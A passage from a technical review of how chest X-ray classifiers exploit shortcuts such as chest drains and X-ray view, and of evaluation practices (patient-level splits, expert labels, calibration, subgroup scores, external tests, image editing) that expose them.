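Pretraining on X-rays gave a gain of 0.03 to 0.05. In related work, Bouaziz and Chebouba included unlabelled CheXpert images in the pretraining. If this network was also pretrained on those images, CheXpert was not a test on data from an entirely new hospital.

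Pretraining also affects how transformers compare with CNNs on ordinary accuracy. *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, an article presenting a chest X-ray dataset, describes a comparison by Park and colleagues on ChestX-ray14. Pretraining on a larger collection of photographs narrowed the gap between transformers and DenseNet-121, but the transformers still did worse on several findings when the data were split by patient. In a side experiment on consolidation, Bouaziz and colleagues' five CNNs scored 0.92 to 0.93, while a small transformer scored 0.88. A second transformer scored 0.54, and they describe its training as unstable.

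A fair test would vary one thing at a time. Fytas and colleagues list ResNet-50 and vision transformer versions of both MGCA and MedCLIP, two methods of learning from X-rays and reports. All four networks were pretrained on the same Boston data. Fine-tuning all four on the same patient-disjoint split of ChestX-ray14, then scoring them with markers visible, covered and swapped, would show how much of any difference comes from the architecture.

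### Showing the network where the disease is

In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network relies less on shortcuts if its training data mark where the disease is. Radiologists labelled 34,501 X-rays for nine findings, using the images and written reports, and drew boxes around the signs of disease. The team trained a copy of CheXNet on the yes-or-no labels alone and a second network, CheXDet, on the boxes.

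On new images from the same source as the training data, CheXNet had an AUROC of 0.93 for fractures. Elsewhere its score fell almost to chance, and CheXDet did better:

| Test images | CheXNet, fractures | CheXDet, fractures |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 images with Google's labels | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| PadChest | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The boxes may not explain the whole difference. CheXDet also had a different architecture from CheXNet, and its 768 by 768 images had 2.25 times as many pixels as CheXNet's 512 by 512 images. The extra detail should help with fractures, which can be very fine lines.

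Luo and colleagues also scored how well each network located disease. For pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, CheXDet scored 0.55 and CheXNet 0.04. The test put CheXNet at a disadvantage because CheXNet does not produce boxes. The team instead drew boxes around the bright areas of its attention maps, and counted a box as correct only if the area it shared with the radiologist's box was more than half of the area the two covered together. A blurry map can fail that test even when it is centred on the right place.

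Developers can use this method without knowing what the shortcut is, but they need bounding boxes. Pneumonia was one of the nine findings, and PadChest has labels for it, but Luo and colleagues highlight their results for fractures and pneumothorax. The Google labels in this test do not cover pneumonia. The RSNA pneumonia set has boxes around opacities, so researchers could repeat the experiment on the pneumonia-like shadows in ChestX-ray14.

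Developers can also cover the cue before training. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes networks trained on wrist X-rays that focused on the text markers. When researchers covered the markers before training, the networks focused on the bones. Covering works only for cues in a known location, and it cannot remove a cue spread over the whole image, such as the X-ray view.

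### Starting from a finding without the skew

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed that a DenseNet-121 could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray with an AUROC of 0.96 and their age group with an AUROC above 0.90. The X-rays came from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. At least two clinicians had reviewed each patient's chart and images and judged how likely pneumonia and heart failure were.

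The team then built training data in which heart failure was linked to age over 63, and test data without that link. A network trained in the ordinary way had an AUROC of 0.66 for heart failure (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77).

As an alternative, the team first trained the whole network to detect pneumonia, using data in which pneumonia was not linked to age. They then froze everything except the last layer, which has about a thousand weights, and trained that layer on the skewed heart-failure data. The AUROC rose to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). The idea is that the frozen layers have learned to detect signs such as fluid in the lungs, which help with both diseases, but not the patient's age, which did not help predict pneumonia. The last layer is too small to learn to detect age on its own.

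The method does not require the developer to know which attribute is skewed in the heart-failure data, but it does require a related finding without the same skew. The study used pneumonia as that finding, so it does not show that the method protects a pneumonia classifier. To use the method for pneumonia in ChestX-ray14, a developer would need another lung finding that is no more common in bedridden patients than in others, and there may not be one.

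Freezing a network does not by itself prevent a classifier from relying on shortcuts. Kina and Petersen also froze MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight and trained only a small classifier on top of each, and both classifiers relied on chest drains. These large networks had probably already learned to represent drains, so the classifiers could use that information directly.

### Correcting the scores for each group

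Kina and Petersen treat a shortcut as a problem of calibration, meaning how well a network's probabilities match how often the disease occurs. If pneumothorax is present in 75 per cent of the training images with a drain and 25 per cent of those without, the network learns to start from a high probability when it sees a drain and a low one when it does not. Their correction takes out that starting point. When the target is a prevalence of 50 per cent in both groups, it amounts to:

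corrected odds = odds × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the prevalence in the image's own group, and the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. A score of 0.75 for an image with a drain corresponds to odds of 3. Multiplying by 0.25/0.75 gives odds of 1, or a probability of 0.5. A score of 0.25 for an image without a drain also becomes 0.5. The two images therefore contain equally strong evidence of pneumothorax apart from the drain. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve for each group on the validation images.

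The correction brought the DenseNet's AUROC to 0.73 in both tests, up from 0.226 when the drain was misleading and down from 0.995 when it was helpful. The correction therefore lowers accuracy wherever drains are still linked to pneumothorax. MedSigLIP's AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.874 with misleading drains and fell from 0.893 to 0.757 with helpful ones. It was now higher with misleading drains than with helpful ones, which suggests that the correction went too far.

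These figures may overstate how useful the method is for the patients who most need a diagnosis. The correction shifts the scores of a whole group but normally keeps their order within the group, so it cannot make the network better at distinguishing between patients without drains. Both tests compare only patients with a drain against patients without one, where a shift has the greatest effect. The test set also had only 100 images. If each comparison used 25 images with pneumothorax and 25 without, an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.07.

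The developer has to know what the shortcut is and whether each image contains it, both when fitting the curves and whenever the classifier is used. Kina and Petersen did not test pneumonia. The X-ray view would be a natural shortcut to test, because ChestX-ray14 records it for every image and hospitals know it when they take the X-ray.

### A clinician names the shortcut

In the drain experiment of *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, a clinician asked a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) for a pneumothorax classifier that did not depend on chest drains. ChestX-ray14 has no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a drain detector on NEATX, and the clinician agreed. The agent used the detector's output to balance the training images. It also trained the classifier against a second network trained to detect drains from the classifier's internal features,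 much as Janizek and colleagues had done with the X-ray view. The agent could try up to 30 changes to its program and kept only those that improved the validation score.

| Measure | Without the clinician's request | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation with drains, ChestX-ray14 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Share of false alarms that were on images with a drain | 40% | 19% |
| Share of missed pneumothoraces that had no drain | 84% | 32% |
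| AUROC on images without a drain, SIIM-ACR | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| AUROC on images without a drain, VinDr-CXR | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| AUROC on images without a drain, Nagoya hospital | 0.701 | 0.898 |

The last three rows are the most convincing, because they come from other datasets and measure accuracy on untreated patients. Unlike Kina and Petersen's correction, this training made the network better at ranking patients without drains. The agent made several changes at once, so the study does not show which of them caused the improvement.

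The finished classifier detected 68 per cent of pneumothoraces without a drain and 55 per cent of those with one. The training may have overcorrected, or the drained cases may have been harder to see because the drain had already removed much of the air.

The drain labels are questionable. According to the agent's usage notes, 16 per cent of false alarms would fall on images with a drain if drains played no role, which implies that the detector found drains in about 16 per cent of the images without pneumothorax. The network that supplied Pedersen and colleagues' labels found them in 46 per cent of such images in the official test set. At least one of these figures must be far off, and the first two rows of the table depend on the detector.

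The experiment did not cover pneumonia, and it relied on the clinician suspecting the right cue. Researchers had known about the drain cue for pneumothorax since 2019, but pneumonia has no single cue as obvious for a clinician to name.

Training against a second network can also do harm. Bouaziz and colleagues used this method to make a network's features look the same for ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. As they gave the second network more influence, the AUROC on CheXpert first rose and then fell. A developer could find the best point only by testing on labelled images from the other hospital.

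## Which evaluation practices reduce the distortion?

Keeping all of a patient's images in the same training, validation or test set removes patient leakage, and having several radiologists label the test images removes much of the label noise. Shortcuts are harder to rule out because a cue such as the X-ray view can help a classifier in every test set a team has.

Suppose a team fine-tunes a DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14 and gets an AUROC of 0.77 for pneumonia on a random fifth of the images. The table lists eight steps for working out how far to trust that score.

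| Step | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by patient and resample patients for the confidence interval | Patient leakage, intervals that are too narrow | Wrong labels, shortcuts | Almost nothing |
| Repeat on several splits | A lucky choice of test patients | Wrong labels, shortcuts | One training run per split |
| Have several radiologists label the test images | Label errors that the classifier has learned to copy | Pneumonia that does not show on the X-ray | Radiologists' time |
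| Fix a threshold, then report sensitivity, specificity and precision | A good AUROC that hides too many false alarms | Wrong labels, shortcuts | Almost nothing |
| Check calibration | Probabilities that are too high or too low | Poor ranking | Labelled images from each hospital |
| Score by view, device, age and sex | Reliance on those cues, groups with poor results | Cues that nobody recorded | Device labels, many more pneumonia images |
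| Compare with a baseline that never sees the image | A score that patient data alone could reach | Cues outside the patient data | Almost nothing |
| Test at another hospital | Cues specific to the NIH | Cues that both hospitals share | Access to data with comparable labels |

### Splitting by patient, more than once

How much splitting the data by patient lowers the score depends on how often a patient's label stays the same. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* measured the drop on 29,083 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. An earlier project had given all of a patient's X-rays the same diagnoses and the same measurements, such as age and blood counts. With the X-rays split at random, models that used only the measurements reached an average F2 of 0.791 over eight diagnoses. (F2 is a version of F1 that gives recall four times the weight of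 precision.) A lookup table that found a training X-ray with identical measurements and copied its label reached 0.788. With each patient's X-rays kept on one side of the split, the models scored 0.280, and calling every X-ray positive scored 0.282.

Leakage mattered far less when the labels came from each X-ray's own report, as they do in ChestX-ray14. With those labels, splitting at random instead of by patient changed the image models' lead over predicting positive for every X-ray by at most 0.002. However, these models were small classifiers on top of frozen image networks. A fully fine-tuned network can memorise more, so leakage could raise its score more.

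To get a confidence interval, the team draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as it started with. It scores all their images, repeats this 1,000 times and takes the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the scores. For an average such as specificity, a rough formula shows how much the number of images per patient matters:

true variance / variance if images were independent = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

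Here m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between errors on images of the same patient. The official test set has about nine images per patient. If ρ were 0.3 (an illustrative value), the ratio would be 3.4, and the correct interval would be 1.8 times as wide as one that treats the images as independent.

Training on five random splits shows how much the score depends on the choice of patients. But the five training sets share most of their images, so the usual standard error is too small. The MIMIC-CXR study corrects for this:

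variance of the average = s² × (1/k + test size / training size)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and k is the number of splits. Baltruschat and colleagues' pneumonia scores had a standard deviation of about 0.015 over five splits. With 70 per cent of the data for training and 20 per cent for testing, the correction widens the 95 per cent interval from ±0.019 to ±0.029. The team should also report its score on the official split so that other researchers can compare it with their own.

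### Test labels from radiologists

At least three radiologists should read each test image without seeing the report, then discuss their disagreements. They need a definition they can apply to an image, such as the RSNA's.

The number of pneumonia images largely determines how precise the result is. When positives are much rarer than negatives, a standard approximation for the AUROC, A, is:

standard error ≈ √[(2A² / (1 + A) − A²) / number of positives]

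The table applies this to an AUROC of 0.85, assuming one image per patient. The reading times assume three readings per image at one minute each.

| Test images | With pneumonia | 95% interval | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 13 | ±0.13 | 50 hours |
| 10,000 at random | 130 | ±0.04 | 500 hours |
| 420, chosen to include more pneumonia | 50 | ±0.07 | 21 hours |
| 1,000, chosen to include more pneumonia | 200 | ±0.03 | 50 hours |

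Choosing images that are likely to be positive saves a lot of time, but it changes the mix of patients. The team can correct for this by weighting the images. For example, it might read one in five of the images labelled pneumonia and one in 200 of those labelled No Finding, then count each pneumonia image five times and each No Finding image 200 times when it calculates the scores. The weights restore the dataset's real mix but widen the confidence intervals, because one missed pneumonia among the No Finding images counts as 200.

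Radiologists will call some images uncertain. Fytas and colleagues left such images out of the scoring, which is common practice but probably makes the test easier. Evaluators should report how many images they left out, and what the score would be if those images all counted as positive or all as negative. They should also score the classifier against the original labels, since changing the labels can change how models rank.

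### Thresholds and probabilities

The team chooses a threshold on the validation images and keeps it for the test, and the criterion it uses affects the results. In the MIMIC-CXR study, a pneumonia model with a threshold chosen for the best F2 found 93 per cent of the positive X-rays but correctly classified only 26 per cent of the others as negative. Its precision was 33 per cent in data where 28 per cent of the X-rays were positive, so a positive prediction added little information.

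The team then restates its results for the patients the classifier is meant for. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 70 per cent has a precision of about 3 per cent on ChestX-ray14. If 100 of 1,000 patients with a cough and fever had pneumonia, the same classifier would flag 340 patients, including 70 with pneumonia, and miss 30 cases, giving a precision of 21 per cent. The team can also restate the precision-recall area by recalculating the precision at every threshold. These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which may not be true if the new patients are less ill or have different diseases.

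The team checks calibration by sorting the test images by predicted probability, dividing them into groups and comparing each group's average prediction with the share of pneumonia cases in that group. Kina and Petersen point out that a calibrated network's average prediction must equal the prevalence in its data, so the network needs recalibrating wherever the prevalence differs.

Training methods for rare diseases can also distort the probabilities. Suppose the team weighted its training errors as the CheXNet team did, so that an error on a positive image counted 82 times as much as one on a negative image. The network with the lowest loss would then give:

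network's odds = 82 × true odds

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9, so the true odds would be 9/82, or 0.11, a probability of about 10 per cent. At a hospital where 10 per cent of patients have pneumonia, the same score would mean a probability of 50 per cent. These adjustments for prevalence do not change the AUROC.

*Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* found that balancing the classes in training worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the label (0 or 1), by 0.02 to 0.08. Most of the selected models scored far worse than a rule that used the prevalence in the training data as every patient's predicted probability.

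### Results by group and simple baselines

Scoring AP and PA images separately shows how well the classifier works within each view. If, for example, 60 per cent of the pneumonia images and 40 per cent of the others were AP, the classifier could use the view as a cue. Testing for this also requires comparing positives from one view with negatives from the other.

| Pneumonia image | Image without pneumonia | Share of pairs | AUROC |
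|---|---|---|---|
| AP | AP | 24% | 0.74 |
| PA | PA | 24% | 0.74 |
| AP | PA | 36% | 0.86 |
| PA | AP | 16% | 0.58 |
| All | All | 100% | 0.76 |

The classifier ranks pneumonia patients who are well enough to stand above bedridden patients without pneumonia only 58 per cent of the time. The overall score can make the view seem unimportant, because it is 0.76, close to the 0.74 within each view.

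Small sample sizes limit subgroup analysis. The official test list has 555 images labelled pneumonia. Dividing them by view, sex and two age bands leaves about 70 per group on average, so an AUROC of 0.77 would have a confidence interval of at least ±0.06.

Labelling devices takes extra work, and using software to do it introduces errors. Kina and Petersen trained a network to find chest drains in CheXpert, but its AUROC was only 0.84 on 60 test images, so they kept just the images with very high or very low drain scores. This reduces labelling errors, but the remaining images may not be typical.

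A baseline model that doesn't use the X-ray shows how much the image adds to the classifier's accuracy. It can be a simple model fitted to the view, age and sex of the training patients, then scored on the same test set as the classifier. If the data come from several hospitals, the baseline should include the hospital too. If the baseline reached an AUC of 0.62, the classifier's 0.77 would be a gain of 0.15 over the baseline, which is a more useful comparison than its gain of 0.27 over guessing.

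In the MIMIC-CXR study, a baseline model that used only age and the diagnoses from earlier hospital stays outperformed a classifier that used only the X-ray, with an average AUROC of 0.741 against 0.637 over eight diagnoses. Combining the two raised the average to 0.766. Earlier diagnoses mostly helped with chronic conditions. For pneumonia, predicting the disease in everyone who had had it before gave an F2 of 0.272, compared with 0.690 for calling every X-ray positive.

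ChestX-ray14 has no medical histories, but it numbers each patient's X-rays in order. An evaluation could therefore include a baseline that repeats the label of the patient's previous X-ray.

### A test at another hospital

The external images must come from patients whose X-rays were not used in training, which rules out the RSNA pneumonia set and the other collections built from ChestX-ray14. This includes the X-rays used to pretrain any network the classifier is built on. RAD-DINO, a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled chest X-rays, was trained on 96.6 per cent of the X-rays in the MIMIC-CXR study. Only 228 of the study's 10,479 patients had no X-rays in RAD-DINO's training list, too few for a separate test.

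A team testing an NIH-trained classifier at another hospital should first apply the NIH threshold unchanged, then recalibrate on a small local sample and test again on the remaining images. If the classifier does badly only before recalibration, its scores have shifted but it still ranks the images well. If the AUROC is also low, the team should test a network trained at that hospital on the same images and check whether the hospital's labels mean the same thing as the NIH labels.

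A good result can still come from a shortcut that works at both hospitals, such as the X-ray view.

### Editing the X-ray

DeGrave and colleagues swapped side markers between X-rays to check that their classifier relied on the markers. Image generators now allow this kind of test for cues that nobody could edit by hand.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool of the same name that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray. It builds on RoentGen, which other researchers made by fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. RoentMod adds random noise to the X-ray, then removes it step by step while a text prompt, such as "right upper lobe pneumonia", guides the result. One setting controls how much of the original the tool may change, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. The team used 0.4, which usually produced the finding and kept the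 patient's anatomy recognisable. This kind of editing could in principle also remove a finding, but the team tested only additions.

A radiologist and a radiology resident reviewed 800 edited X-rays, each reading half. They considered 93 per cent realistic and saw the requested pneumonia in 89 per cent of the images that should have shown it. They saw no unedited X-rays, so it is unclear how many real ones they would have called unrealistic. As a side effect of the edits, an enlarged heart appeared in 35 to 50 per cent of the images for most other prompts, and in 92 per cent of those for oedema.

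Cooke and colleagues then added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and recorded how four existing classifiers' scores for the other findings changed. They converted each score to its percentile among that classifier's scores on the whole dataset.

- Google's ELIXR-B, a model trained on X-rays and reports, reacted most strongly. Its pneumonia and oedema scores rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when the team added some other finding.
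- Ark+, a vision transformer trained on six public datasets, reacted least, but an added lung mass still raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points.
- A DenseNet-121 trained on four datasets reacted strongly to masses, oedema, fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart.
- A DenseNet-121 trained only on ChestX-ray14 reacted less than the one trained on four datasets.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use any sign of illness as a shortcut to every diagnosis. This is plausible, but some of the score increases may be reasonable. Oedema and pneumonia can look alike on an X-ray, so a careful radiologist might also suspect pneumonia after the edit. The unrequested changes to the heart may also have raised some scores.

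Editing a feature that is not a disease avoids part of this problem. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built a generator that can redraw a ChestX-ray14 image as if it had been taken from the other direction. They trained ten classifiers to detect effusion (fluid around the lung) on datasets with increasingly strong artificial links between effusion and the view. Switching the view changed 11 per cent of predictions when there was no link and 47 per cent when the link was strongest. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten, so it did not clearly reveal the growing reliance on the view.

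The edits are imperfect here too. After a change of view, a separate classifier's reading for effusion matched the patient's original label only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 81 to 83 per cent after a change of sex or age. Some of the 11 per cent probably comes from the editing itself, so the rise to 47 per cent is better evidence. Adding the redrawn images to the training data kept the rate at about 12 per cent even with the strongest link, compared with 59 per cent in that comparison for a classifier trained without them. Repeating the experiment on pneumonia would show how much the view affects the team's classifier.

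### Retraining on edited images

Cooke and colleagues also trained a DenseNet-121 on 65,315 real ChestX-ray14 images and 136,000 synthetic ones. They compared it with the published DenseNet-121 that other researchers had trained on ChestX-ray14 alone. These are the AUROCs for pneumonia:

| Test images | ChestX-ray14 alone | With synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| PadChest | 0.67 | 0.69 |
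| CheXpert | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Most of the gain did not carry over to other hospitals. When Janizek and colleagues made a pneumonia classifier ignore the X-ray view, its score fell at the hospital that supplied the training data and rose elsewhere. Here the score rose most on ChestX-ray14 itself, so something other than the removal of shortcuts may explain much of the improvement. Different teams also trained the two networks on different data. A fair control would be the same network trained the same way without the synthetic images.

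The published network may have been trained on some of the test images, which would make the gain look smaller than it is. It is also unclear which images the new network was trained on. Cooke and colleagues report using only 64,628 images, all PA views of adults, but their training set alone is larger.

The new network reacted much less to unrelated findings, but an added mass still raised its pneumonia score too much. It also tended to underestimate one finding when another was present, probably because each edit had added only one finding.

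### What heat maps can and cannot show

Many methods for making heat maps (saliency maps) use the gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

Cooke and colleagues cite studies in which heat maps barely changed when researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing about pneumonia, so a map that stays nearly the same mostly reflects the edges and shapes in the image. Spotting a pattern also means looking through many maps, and it is easy to remember the striking ones.

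Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of the X-ray influenced the classifier, not which features it used there. A classifier that relies on the X-ray view or a chest drain can produce a map centred on the lungs, so such a map is weak evidence that the classifier avoids shortcuts. A map that highlights a side marker is still a good reason to investigate.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that methods for explaining a network's output should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because external tests can miss shortcuts. They used such methods well in their own experiments, editing the images to test what the heat maps suggested. For the imagined classifier, a few dozen heat maps would be an easy way to decide which edits to try.

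### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Three checklists apply to a study like this one. The current version of the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) has 44 items and appears in the EQUATOR Network's register of reporting guidelines. TRIPOD+AI, also from 2024, covers prediction models and replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. STARD-AI, from 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, its items cover where the data came from, how people labelled and processed them, any external evaluation, and fairness.

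A study can follow a reporting checklist and still be unsound. CLAIM requires authors to state the level at which they separated the data, such as image, patient or institution. A team that writes "we split the data by image" meets this requirement but still has patient leakage. The statement does let readers see the problem, which they often cannot in the ChestX-ray14 literature. Another tool, PROBAST+AI (2025), helps readers judge whether a prediction study's design is likely to have biased its results.

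Surveys of how many pneumonia classifiers follow these guidelines are hard to find, but some exist for other areas of medical imaging. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* scored 325 studies against CLAIM. They averaged 19.8 of the 38 points for methods (52 per cent), although nearly all had a suitable title and abstract. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* found an average adherence of 71 per cent among 34 imaging studies. Only 11 had an external test, and only six reported how much their readers varied. The studies were also inconsistent in reporting how they had divided their data.

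The length of the checklists may be part of the reason. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to its use.

### How much testing is enough?

The eight steps conflict when time and money are short. Testing on a small set of images with expert labels measures something close to what doctors care about, but imprecisely. CheXNeXt's test on 420 images was consistent with the network being anywhere from 0.09 worse than radiologists on pneumonia to 0.12 better. The 25,596 images of the official test set give a much narrower interval, but label errors may have shifted the score by more than the width of that interval.

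A team can use the expert set to estimate roughly how good the classifier is and the large set to compare successive versions of it. The comparison is only reliable if the label errors do not favour one version over another, so important choices between versions should be checked on the expert set. A difference that is not statistically significant in a small set does not show that the versions are equally good.

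Researchers also disagree about test sets balanced on a suspected cue, like those Kina and Petersen used for chest drains. The invented AUROCs for AP and PA images show what is at stake. The same classifier, with the same four AUROCs, would get these overall scores:

| Mix of patients | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
| 60% of pneumonia images and 40% of the others are AP | 0.76 |
| 50% of both are AP (balanced) | 0.73 |
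| 40% of pneumonia images and 60% of the others are AP | 0.70 |

The balanced score removes any advantage a classifier gets from the view, so it allows a fair comparison of classifiers. But the first and third hospitals would get different scores. Kina and Petersen summarise their two drain tests with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of two values. Their CNN's two AUROCs have an ordinary average of 0.61 but a harmonic mean of 0.37. The low harmonic mean is a useful warning about reliance on drains, although no hospital has patients like those in either test.

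The choice of test should depend on who will use the classifier. A hospital needs a test on a representative sample of its own patients, with separate results for those who walk in and those in bed. A company that plans to sell the classifier to many hospitals cannot know each hospital's mix of patients, so it also needs the balanced test and the lowest score in any group.
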